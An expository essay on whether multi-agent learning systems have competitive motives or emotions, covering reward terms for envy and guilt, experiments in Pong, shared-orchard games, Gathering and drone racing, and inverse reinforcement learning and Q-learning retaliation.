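# Competitive Motives and Emotions in Multi-Agent Learning Systems

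## Learning agents, payoffs, and the meaning of rivalry, motive and emotion

A multi-agent learning system is a set of computer programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment where each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. The agents may play a board game, bid in an auction, set prices or negotiate a contract. Their behaviour often resembles a human contest: they undercut each other, retaliate after a bad turn, sabotage an opponent's position and hold out for a better deal. Observers then describe them as "aggressive", "envious" or "vengeful". *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that both users and researchers frequently anthropomorphize agents built on language models, meaning that they describe the agents in terms of human thoughts, wants or feelings.

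Whether such an agent wants to beat its opponent, or is ever angry, depends partly on the kind of agent and partly on the sense of the words. "Agent" covers programs with very different histories, and "motive" and "emotion" have weaker and stronger senses. An agent can meet a weak sense of either word and fall well short of a strong one.

### Two kinds of agent

The older kind of agent learns from scratch by reinforcement learning, a training method that works through trial and reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the cards in its hand. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, gives each available action a probability, and the agent takes one. The environment changes in response to what all the agents did and sends each of them a reward,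 which is just a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely, and the loop starts again. The quantity the algorithm tries to raise is the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about a third of a point today. This matters for competitive behaviour because hitting back usually costs something at once and pays, if it pays at all, later.

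The designer writes the reward and does not have to include any wish to win in it. Such an agent typically starts out acting more or less at random, with no language and no concept of a grudge. If it ends up retaliating, that is because retaliation increased its reward during training, or came along with something else that did.

Language-model agents are trained differently. Developers first train a model to predict text across an enormous body of human writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its responses and tasks with a reward. Finally, someone gives it a goal in a prompt ("get the lowest price you can"). Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that complex behaviours like negotiation and deception rarely come from the model alone, and arise when builders place it in a larger system with memory, planning and tools.

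Such an agent has absorbed a great deal about how people write when they are losing. It can produce a threat on its first turn, before it has any experience of the game at hand. The same hostile move therefore calls for a different explanation in each kind of agent. In the first it points to a history of rewards; in a language-model agent it may point to human text, to later training, or to the wording of the prompt. (The line is not sharp, since developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on language models as well.)

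### Payoffs, games and self-play

Game theory describes the situations these agents face. A game specifies the players, the strategies open to them and a payoff for each player in each outcome. "Payoff" here means what the outcome is worth to that player, excluding any concern for the other players.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Let $u_1$ be the agent's payoff and $u_2$ its opponent's. Since $u_2 = -u_1$, the agent's lead over its opponent is $u_1 - u_2 = 2u_1$. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore ranks every outcome in the same order as an agent that cares only about its lead, so even very aggressive play does not reveal which of the two motives an agent has.

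Most situations outside board games mix common and opposed interests. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to confess or to lie. In the version in Zhang and colleagues' self-play survey, two liars serve 2 years each and two confessors serve 7 years each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Confessing takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does (1 instead of 2, or 7 instead of 8). So two suspects who each consider only their own sentence both confess, and each serves 7 years when they could have served 2. This may look like betrayal to an onlooker, but neither suspect needs any ill will to confess.

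A learning agent also needs opponents, and in self-play these are copies or past versions of itself. A common scheme keeps a population of policies, trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that population, adds the new policy to it and repeats. The opponents improve as the agent does, and self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise in games such as Go and chess. Its best-known successes are in zero-sum games, but self-play can also be used in other games. An agent that has only played copies of itself has had no particular opponent to single out, so self-play is an odd setting in which to look for a personal enemy.

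### Four things that ordinary speech runs together

Suppose two programs bid for advertising space on behalf of two shoe companies, and one keeps outbidding the other. Calling the programs rivals could mean at least four things.

Calling two learning agents rivals could mean that they compete, which is a fact about their situation. *The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) recounts that the psychologist Morton Deutsch defined competition in 1949 as a setting in which one participant's success comes at the failure of the other. Two vending machines in the same corridor compete in roughly this sense, but we can't infer anything about their internal workings from that.

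Rivalry could mean that one program behaves as a human rival would. Perhaps it bids higher against one competitor than against others, or keeps bidding after the price exceeds the value of what is for sale. The term "rivalry-like behaviour" describes what an observer can record without specifying its cause. A bidding program might raise its offers against one competitor because that competitor usually drops out when the bids rise.

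The remark could also credit the program with a competitive motive, meaning that it wants to do better than the other and would give up some of its own payoff to do so. Psychologists who study "social value orientation" distinguish this motive from self-interest. In the version that *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses, an individualistic player maximizes its own payoff, a prosocial player maximizes joint outcomes or considers the welfare of others, and a competitive player maximizes the difference between its own payoff and everyone else's. The individualistic and competitive aims are different, though they often lead to the same move. The researchers applied the scheme to 360 samples of reasoning that language-model agents produced in a simulated society, but they left out the competitive category on the grounds that their agents optimized their own payoff directly. That choice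 is defensible for their setting, but it means we cannot tell from their results whether any of the reasoning was competitive.

Finally, the speaker might mean that the program is angry or envious. An emotion is more than a preference about outcomes. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) adopts the standard psychological account of envy, in which a person who lacks someone else's advantage either wants it too or wishes the other person did not have it, usually with some discomfort or hostility. Psychologists call envy benign when it drives people to improve themselves and malicious when it drives them to pull the other person down. Theories differ on what else a state needs to count as an emotion, and on what a disposition needs to count as a desire.

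Opposed payoffs, rivalry, competitive motives and emotions do not always occur together. A woman can envy her neighbour's garden when nothing is at stake between them, and two friends can play a hard game of tennis without wanting to see each other fail.

### Rivalry among people

Psychologists define rivalry more narrowly than competition. Kilduff and colleagues define it as a subjective competitive relationship in which one party feels more involved, and perceives higher stakes, than the objective situation explains. Beating a rival matters more because of who the rival is, even when money, reputation and other tangible stakes are the same. Rivalry need not be mutual.

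They tested the idea on American college basketball. Student sportswriters rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly their university's team regarded each other team in its conference as a rival. Differences in how much rivalry teams felt towards opponents in general accounted for 4.6 percent of the variation in ratings, differences in how much they attracted from opponents in general for 26.2 percent, and the particular pairing for 50.4 percent. The remainder was disagreement among raters. As an example of a pairing effect, Oregon State's sportswriters rated the rivalry with the University of Oregon at 10, although their average rating across all opponents was only 5.5 and Oregon's average rating from its opponents was only 5.25.

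Ratings by sportswriters are indirect evidence about teams, but players and coaches at the 11 universities that also replied gave very similar answers. Games with one standard deviation more rivalry also had about 0.33 more blocked shots, a modest increase of 4.5 percent. The phrase "held constant" is harder to defend. Neighbouring teams compete for the same local fans and recruits, so some of what looks like rivalry may be higher stakes, as Kilduff and colleagues concede. But pairs with a history of close results were stronger rivals even after controls for how similar the two teams were in standing, and a close game from decades ago seems unlikely to add any tangible stake to the next one.

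They also suggest that rivals may sacrifice their own gains to limit each other's, though there was little chance to check this in basketball. This is the behaviour to look for in artificial agents, where experimenters can control the stakes much more tightly than in a sports league.

### Holding the payoff fixed

The test is to hold the agent's own payoff fixed, change only the opponent's payoff or identity, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. An agent driven only by its own payoff has no reason to prefer one option to another, so if it still shows a steady preference, something about the opponent is affecting its choice.

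In *Variations in limited resources allocation towards friends and strangers*, Butovskaya, Rostovtseva and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this test with 2,253 children and adolescents from seven ethnic groups in Tanzania and Russia. In what they call the Envy game, the player always kept one sweet and decided whether an imagined partner got none, one or two. Players gave two sweets in 47.4 percent of decisions, one in 41.7 percent and none in 10.9 percent. Each child played once with a friend in mind and once with a stranger, and friends received more. Many children were therefore not indifferent to the partner's share, and their choices depended partly on who the partner was.

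A child who gives one sweet when giving two would not reduce their own share may dislike being behind, or may prefer equality. Giving none is stronger evidence of rivalry, because it puts the child ahead and makes the outcome unequal. But a player who did not care about the other's share might also give none, either by choosing at random or by picking the first option, so the experimenter needs to run many trials and shuffle the order of the options.

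An agent's future payoffs must also be held fixed. *The Associations between Perceived Parenting Styles, Empathy, and Altruistic Choices*, which used a similar game with Chinese children, relied on single rounds with anonymous partners because generosity in repeated play may be a way to gain later favours. Hostility raises the same problem. An agent that punishes an opponent in round three may be trying to get better treatment in round four, in which case its own payoff was not fixed.

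Work on chimpanzees applies the test to subjects that cannot report what they feel. In an early design, described in *In spite of ourselves* (Max Planck Society, 2006), a chimpanzee could pull a rope to send food to a neighbour or to an empty room, and got nothing itself either way. The animals showed neither altruism nor spite. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reported later experiments in which chimpanzees performed an action that took little effort and gave another chimpanzee access to food, but did so just as often when the action blocked the food. A researcher who tested only one of these outcomes would have concluded that chimpanzees are helpful or that they are spiteful, depending on which outcome was tested.

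How an agent responds to a loss can depend on what caused it. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, found that chimpanzees retaliated against one that had stolen their food, but did not knock food out of another's reach merely because the outcome was bad for themselves. "Vengeful" here describes how they responded to theft. Whether the retaliation also discouraged further theft is a separate question, which also arises for any learning agent that retaliates.

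For an agent trained by reward, the experimenter can read the agent's "own payoff" off the reward function. For a language-model agent, the prompt defines the payoff, and prompts are imprecise. If the instructions mention a leaderboard, an agent that sacrifices points to stay ahead may simply be doing the task as it understood it.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tested eight language models for "envy-like" choices, without assuming that the models felt anything. One of their menus offers these points (own, peer's): (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6). A model maximizing its own points takes the first option. A model seeking only to be ahead can take the second, giving up one point to turn a deficit of two into a lead of three. A model maximizing its lead takes the last and ends with −1 points. Because the model's own points vary along with the peer's,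 this is not a pure fixed-payoff test, but it can show how many points a model will give up for a lead, which a fixed-payoff test cannot. The experimenters also told each model whether it was leading or lagging before asking if it wanted to switch, a cue that may suggest that the lead is what counts.

People depart further from purely strategic play when they face a specific, identifiable opponent than when they face an anonymous crowd. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) puts the gap at half a standard deviation or more and predicts that language models will not show it, on the theory that it comes from limits on human computation that the models do not share. Nobody seems to have settled whether this prediction is right. The opposite is also plausible, because the models learned from text by people who treat identifiable opponents differently from anonymous ones, and they could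 have picked up the pattern without sharing the limits that first produced it.

An agent passes this test if it reliably chooses the option that leaves its opponent worse off, even though its own payoff is fixed, there is no later round and the prompt is neutral. Passing is good evidence that the agent's choices depend on how its opponent fares, and so that it is concerned with the opponent in a thin sense. It is not evidence of feeling, because a programmer could get the same result with one line of code that breaks every tie in favour of the outcome with the lowest score for the other side, and nobody would think that program was angry. The test can also miss feelings that are present, since a very envious child may still hand over both sweets.

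## Competition, envy and guilt as terms in an agent's reward

A line of code that breaks ties against the opponent is a crude way to make an agent's choices depend on how the opponent fares. Designers who want that dependence to have a definite strength usually write it into the reward. The simplest way is to add the opponent's payoff, multiplied by a weight:

$$U = x + w\,y$$

Training tries to raise the agent's reward $U = x + wy$, where $x$ is the agent's own payoff and $y$ is the opponent's. With $w = 0$, the reward depends only on the agent's own payoff. The opponent's gains raise the reward if $w$ is positive and lower it if $w$ is negative. If both players have $w = -1$, one maximizes $x - y$ and the other $y - x$. These rewards always add up to zero, so the game becomes zero-sum whatever the original payoffs were.

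*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents for the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each character's reward. A weight called "team spirit" set how much teammates shared their rewards. At 0, each character received reward only for its own actions, and at 1, the five teammates split everything equally.

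Suppose an agent can choose either 5 points for itself and 7 for its opponent, or 4 for itself and 2 for its opponent. An agent that counts only its own payoff takes the first option. If the agent also counts its opponent's payoff with weight $w$, the first option is worth $5 + 7w$ and the second $4 + 2w$, so it prefers the second when $w$ is below −0.2. It then gives up one point to reduce its opponent's payoff by five.

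Psychologists express much the same weight as an angle when they measure social value orientation. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A subject makes six choices, each among nine ways to divide points with another person. After 50 is subtracted from the average amount given and from the average amount kept, the ratio of the first to the second determines the angle. Subjects with angles below −12.04° count as competitive, and those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic.

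*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes learning agents with such an angle in their reward, $x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$, where $y$ is the average reward of the other players. For angles between −90° and 90°, this reward ranks outcomes exactly as the linear form does with $w = \tan\theta$. The competitive band therefore starts at a weight of about −0.21, almost exactly where the agent in the example changes its choice. The labels are coarse, though, since an agent with $w = -0.15$ counts as individualistic but would still give up a point to make its opponent lose seven.

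### Envy and guilt as coefficients

The linear form treats a point taken from an opponent the same way whether the agent is ahead or behind. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different form in 1999. For two players it is

$$U = x - \alpha\max(y - x,\,0) - \beta\max(x - y,\,0)$$

An agent that is behind loses $\alpha$ for each point of the gap, and one that is ahead loses $\beta$ for each point of its lead. People often call the first penalty envy and the second guilt. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) are careful to call them "reductionist models" of those emotions.

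In the same choice, the first option leaves the agent two points behind and is worth $5 - 2\alpha$. The second leaves it two points ahead and is worth $4 - 2\beta$. The agent takes the second when the envy coefficient $\alpha$ exceeds $0.5 + \beta$, so with no guilt term ($\beta = 0$), an $\alpha$ of 0.6 is enough.

An agent with a negative $w$ and an agent with a large $\alpha$ can thus make the same sacrifice, but their incentives differ once they are ahead. A negative $w$ always rewards a wider lead, whereas a positive $\beta$ penalizes it and $\beta = 0$ gives it no effect. The two forms coincide if the designer sets $\beta = -\alpha$, so that a lead adds as much to the reward as an equal deficit subtracts. The formula then becomes $(1 + \alpha)x - \alpha y$, which is the linear form with $w = -\alpha/(1 + \alpha)$.

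"Envy" here is a single coefficient in the reward formula. A designer can change it from 0 to 0.6, and after training the agent will give up a point to lower its opponent's score. The formula does not represent the discomfort and hostility in the psychologists' account of envy.

### Pong from competitive to cooperative

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied a weight of this kind in Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. A separate neural network controlled each paddle and learned only from the screen image and its own reward. A player that missed the ball always received −1. A player that put the ball past its opponent received $\rho$, which the researchers set at nine values from +1 to −1.

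If we take a player's own payoff to be −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then $\rho$ is simply $-w$. The researchers trained the agents for 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps and then had them play ten games at each setting. These are six of the nine results:

| Reward for scoring ($\rho$) | Weight on opponent's payoff ($w$) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
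|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

At the cooperative end, the agents sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth indefinitely. The average number of hits per point jumps from about 6 to about 410 between two neighbouring settings, although the team's popular account, Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, describes the transition from competition to cooperation as smooth. The exact position of the jump is uncertain because the standard deviations there are as large or nearly as large as the averages, and the games seem to come from a single trained pair at each setting.

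The row with $\rho = 0$ is the most instructive because these agents gain nothing when the opponent misses, yet bounce the ball off the walls almost as often as the fully competitive pair. The researchers suggest wall bounces as a measure of aggressive play, because angled shots are harder to return. In the journal version, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards so that the training signal was equally strong at every value of $\rho$. Wall bounces again stayed high from $\rho = 1$ down to 0 and fell only when $\rho$ was negative.

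Their explanation is that scoring ends the exchange before the agent can miss. Even when $\rho$ is slightly negative, so that the agent is penalized when its opponent misses, an agent that cannot keep the ball in play for long may do best by trying to score, because the penalty for its own miss is larger. An agent can therefore play hard to beat its opponent even when its reward penalizes it for the opponent's loss.

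The agents' serving followed the competitive term more closely than their play during rallies did. The fully competitive agents put the ball back into play quickly, and the delay grew as the reward for scoring shrank. At $\rho = 0$ and below, the agents avoided serving altogether, and play resumed only when one of their occasional random actions launched the ball, after around 400 frames.

### Envy and guilt in a shared orchard

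Hughes and colleagues added the Fehr–Schmidt terms to agents' rewards in groups of five that shared a supply of apples, each worth one point. In the game Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain. The chance of regrowth at each step is 5 percent with three or more apples nearby, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none, so overpicking can permanently empty an area. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops the apples from growing, and an agent has to leave the apples to clear it. In both games an agent can fine another, in which case it loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

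With more than two players, each penalty is an average over the other players. The researchers also had to deal with timing, because agents eat apples at different moments and a comparison of rewards step by step would make every apple a momentary inequality. They compared running totals instead:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + r_t$$

$r_t$ is the reward at the current step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is another parameter that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. At that value of $\alpha$, each point by which one of the four other agents is ahead takes 1.25 points off the agent's reward at that step, so giving up a point to fine the leader can be worthwhile.

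A single envious agent among five could keep the apples in Harvest from running out by fining agents that picked too many, which taught them to hold back. This helped the whole group, although the fines themselves destroyed a great deal of reward. The envy term did not help in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent does nothing directly to make cleaning more attractive. The guilt term did help there. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently, because creating more apples for the others was the quickest way to shrink the guilt penalty. But most of the group had to have the term, and selfish agents could exploit those that did.

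When the researchers delayed the envy and guilt signals, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the terms helped largely by penalizing overpicking or idleness long before the orchard failed.

The researchers also ran a test very close to the fixed-payoff test. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the richer agent's remaining apples, but it gained none by doing so. Agents that counted only their own payoff didn't press the button, while agents with the envy term did. We know why they pressed it because the researchers had put envy into their reward.

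### A reward term called rivalry

Barros, Yalcın and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Rivalry in Reinforcement Learning for a Competitive Game*, gave agents a term that they named rivalry and then asked people what the agents were like to play against. The game was Chef's Hat, in which four players race to get rid of their cards. The rivalry score draws on the theory of Kilduff and colleagues, who connect rivalry with similarity, competitiveness and relative performance. In the preregistration, Barros, Tanevska and colleagues (2020) define a person's rivalry with an agent as

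$$R = \frac{S + C + P}{3}$$

$C$ is how competitive the person says they are, and $P$ is the difference in points divided by 15. $S$ is meant to measure similarity, but it is the distance between the person's ratings of their own traits and their ratings of the agent's. It therefore increases as the two become less alike, the opposite of what the theory requires.

The agents computed their own version of the score during play. They predicted the person's traits from the cards played and used their own estimated chance of winning in place of competitiveness. The researchers added this score to the ordinary reward with a weight of 0.2, which they chose after 1,000 simulated games.

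In a first experiment, 28 people played against two agents trained by different algorithms and one that moved at random. Rivalry scores were higher for the trained agents than for the random one, but did not differ significantly between the two algorithms. In a second experiment, with 25 completed games, people played against an agent with the rivalry term, a similar agent without it, and one that had stopped learning. The agent with the rivalry term got the highest rivalry scores, but it also played best, and performance is part of the score.

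The ratings give little sign that people noticed a rival. People's ratings of how similar each agent was to them, and of how motivated they were to play it, did not differ significantly between the three agents. It is safer to conclude that people could tell they had met a stronger player than to accept the claim in the paper's abstract that humans can detect specific social characteristics in rival agents. People in the second experiment scored higher than those in the first (3.06 against 2.25 on average), but they were a different group and faced a different set of agents.

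### Mixed populations

More recent work often mixes attitudes or combines several reward terms. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines an altruism weight with a fairness preference to encourage cooperation. In *Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes*, Liebana, Lozano Iglesias and colleagues gave agents individualistic, competitive or cooperative reward functions in simulations inspired by the cooking game Overcooked. They report, as a preliminary result, that agents with the same attitude can learn different policies depending on the attitudes of the others. If this holds up, we can't reliably infer an agent's attitude from its policy unless we also know which agents it trained with.

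Names for behaviour can add to the confusion. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) defines an agent's "individual aggressiveness" as the number of times it chooses the action "FIRE" in an episode. This count is easy to reproduce, but the envious agent that policed Harvest would presumably have scored high on it even though it preserved the orchard.

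Researchers can write the attitude into a language-model agent's prompt. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) draws its competitive leaders' angles from the range −12.04° to −45°, which corresponds to weights from about −0.21 to −1. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), players with lower angles rejected more trades. Self-interest could also explain this, since a player may refuse a trade because it is a bad deal.

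### Inferring the reward from behaviour

An observer who sees only an agent's moves must infer its reward, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts a basic obstacle that Ng and Russell noted when they introduced the problem, which is that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same policy. For instance, a reward that is identical for every action makes any behaviour optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

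In zero-sum games, self-interest and a wish to lead result in the same play. So does every other weight $w$ below 1, because the linear form reduces to $U = (1 - w)x$, a positive multiple of the agent's own payoff. An agent with $w = 0.5$, which counts its opponent's payoff half as much as its own, will play chess as ruthlessly as an agent with $w = -1$.

In games with common interests, too, the same behaviour can fit different motives. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) considers two hunters who can each go after a stag or a hare, and who are both seen hunting stag. It gives two sets of rewards consistent with this behaviour. In both, each hunter gets 2 when they hunt stag together. In the first, if one switches to hare while the other stays with stag, both get 0. In the second, the hunter who switches still gets 2 and the partner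 gets −1. If these numbers are payoffs before any concern for the other player, self-interest is enough to explain staying with stag in the first version. In the second, a hunter who stays with stag could harm the partner at no loss to itself but doesn't.

One remedy is to observe the agent in a different situation. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study an agent that responds, not quite perfectly, to whatever policy its opponent commits to. Its choices depend only on how well each action does on average against that policy, so a poacher who always meets the same ranger patrol may reveal little about how he would respond to a different one. They prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed opponent policy can guarantee a good strategy against the agent. If the observer instead picks new policies to probe the agent, the error shrinks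 roughly as one over the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions roughly halve it. This result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows.

Probing an agent's behavior can't reveal every term in its reward. In a one-round game, a bonus that depends only on what the opponent does leaves the agent's best reply unchanged, because nothing the agent does affects the bonus. An agent that earns a point for each of its opponent's blunders will therefore play exactly like an agent that earns nothing for them.

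*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the fair point that we often don't need the exact reward, because every plausible candidate may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, someone who only wants to predict the next chess move can ignore $w$. But we need to know $w$ to tell whether the agent has a competitive motive, and $w$ also matters once the agent moves to a game that is not zero-sum.

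Even an observer who can read the reward has to read all of it to understand what it encourages. The Dota 2 reward table lists −0.6 for killing an enemy hero, which on its own suggests that the agents were trained to avoid kills. Presumably a kill also brought gains that other lines of the table rewarded.

Tournament scoring can reward an agent for harming an opponent even without an envy term. In Chef's Hat, the first player to finish gets 3 points and the others get 2, 1 and 0. In the preregistered design of Barros and colleagues, the basic reward, before any rivalry term, was 1 for the action that won and −0.01 for every other action. Neither rule includes another player's payoff, but an agent can gain by slowing its opponents down as well as by speeding itself up.

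The same thing happens in the choice between (5, 7) and (4, 2) if a prize goes to whoever has more points. The first option loses the prize and the second wins it, so an agent that wants only the prize gives up a point and costs its opponent five. A further choice, between (5, 4) and (4, 1), helps to separate the possible explanations:

| What the agent's reward counts | (5, 7) or (4, 2) | (5, 4) or (4, 1) |
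|---|---|---|
| Its own points only | (5, 7) | (5, 4) |
| Linear form, $w = -0.5$ | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Envy term, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | (4, 2) | (5, 4) |
| A prize for having more points | (4, 2) | Either |

All but the first of these agents make the same sacrifice in the first choice. In the second choice, the agent is ahead with either option, so the envy term is zero and the agent wins the prize regardless. Only the agent with the negative weight still gives up some of its own reward to widen its lead. An agent that seeks the prize might happen to pick (5, 4) every time, and its choices would then match those of the envious agent. An observer who does not know about the prize could then easily mistake the effect of the scoring for envy.

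## How escalation and retaliation arise from learning

A prize for finishing ahead makes an agent's reward depend on how the other players do. Agents can learn to attack each other even without such a prize if they draw on the same limited supply and keep adapting to each other.

Suppose two competing agents learn at the same time. When the first finds a better way to play, the second agent's policy earns less reward. Training then shifts the second agent towards whatever works against the improved opponent, which reduces the first agent's reward in turn. Neither agent needs to know that the other is learning, because each can treat the other as a changing part of the environment. In self-play, the pressure is constant because the agent soon faces any attack it discovers.

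When agents keep adapting to each other, the process produces escalation if what helps one agent hurts the other. Two agents that have to carry a table together also keep adapting to each other, but this isn't escalation because they share a goal.

### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering to study when this happens. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point, and a new one appears in its place after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, and neither agent's reward depends on the other's score.

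Each agent had its own neural network, which received an image of the nearby part of the grid and estimated the long-run reward of eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning and firing. The researchers trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents acted entirely at random at first, but only one time in ten by the end of training. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the rate at which the agents fired while both agents were in play.

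Agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit removed the other agent for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

Agents probably learn to fire the beam because random shots occasionally remove the other agent, leaving the shooter with the apples to itself for a while. The learning rule credits part of the extra reward to the actions that came before it, so the agent fires more often in similar situations. Aiming takes time and the apples come later, so this learning depends on the discount factor. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards turned to the beam more readily.

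When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. This comes close to the fixed-payoff test, because when apples are that plentiful, the other agent's presence makes almost no difference to an agent's own score. Agents motivated to beat their opponent should still have attacked, much as Hughes and colleagues' envious agents pressed their button.

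Leibo and colleagues studied why firing spreads once it starts by training some policies in gentle conditions and others in harsh ones, matching them against each other and recording their scores. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent did better by attacking a peaceful opponent than by sharing the apples with it. It also did better by attacking an aggressive opponent than by ignoring it, because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples that a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

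In Gathering, larger networks led to more firing. The paper's explanation is that firing is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but to hit the other agent it has to track a moving target, which a small network has trouble learning to do. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more if they were close together when one of them caught the prey. Coordinating was the hard part of that game, and larger networks led to more cooperation. The results therefore don't support the idea that more capable agents are generally more hostile. Giving the agents a larger store of past experience to learn from reduced firing in Gathering, apparently because dodging improves more with experience than aiming does.

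*OpenSocialJax* (2026) still uses this design, placing five language-model agents in an orchard where zapping another agent earns no points but removes it temporarily. The prompt explains these rules in advance, so a language model could work out on its first turn that a competitor can't eat apples while it is away, which the 2017 agents had to discover by chance.

### Drones that learned to block

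In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones to race each other, then flew the learned policies on real 32-gram quadcopters. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. Smaller terms discouraged crashes and heavy use of the controls. The reward had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking.

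Unlike the reward in Gathering, this reward depends on who is ahead, so the incentive to hinder the opponent comes from the scoring, but the drones had to discover how to do it. In one real race, the leading drone protected a narrow lead by swinging wide as it entered a gate, which pushed its opponent to the outside and into the gate's frame. The researchers illustrate only this one example and don't report how often the drones did it.

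On the harder of two tracks, a racing drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against a working opponent and 5.3 once the opponent had crashed. Its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. With the opponent out of the race, the drone was certain to collect the bonuses for being first as long as it stayed in the air, so extra speed only added risk. This can explain the slowdown without assuming that the drone lost interest when it had no rival to beat.

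The training records fit the loop described above. The two drones took turns earning more reward as each learned to counter the other's new behavior, while a drone trained alone had a smooth reward curve. Competition also seems to have helped the drones learn things that the reward alone did not teach them. A drone trained with the same reward but no opponent failed all fifty of its three-lap runs on the harder track with obstacles. Drones trained against an opponent won about 91 percent of simulated races against drones trained in other ways.

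Competitively trained drones were less reliable against opponents unlike the ones they had trained with. In real races against a drone that flew erratically, the competitively trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead.

### Retaliation in a table of numbers

To retaliate, an agent has to respond to something its opponent has just done. This is easiest to see in Q-learning, the method behind the Gathering agents, when the agent uses a table in place of a neural network. The table has a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then choosing well afterwards. After every step the agent updates one entry:

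$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest entry in the row for that situation. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in its current row, but occasionally tries a random one.

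Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price every day. Each earns 4 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and each shop's pricing agent sees only the two prices from the day before.

Now suppose that both agents have learned to charge the high price after a day on which the prices matched and the low price after a day on which they differed. Staying high forever is worth $4/(1-0.9) = 40$. An agent that undercuts once earns 5, then 2 on the day when both are low, and then 4 a day again:

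$$5 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 40 = 39.2$$

One day of joint low prices is therefore enough to make undercutting a slight loss. The same arithmetic gives every entry in the table, which is identical for the two agents:

| Yesterday's prices | Value of charging high | Value of charging low |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 40 | 39.2 |
| One high, one low | 35.2 | 38 |
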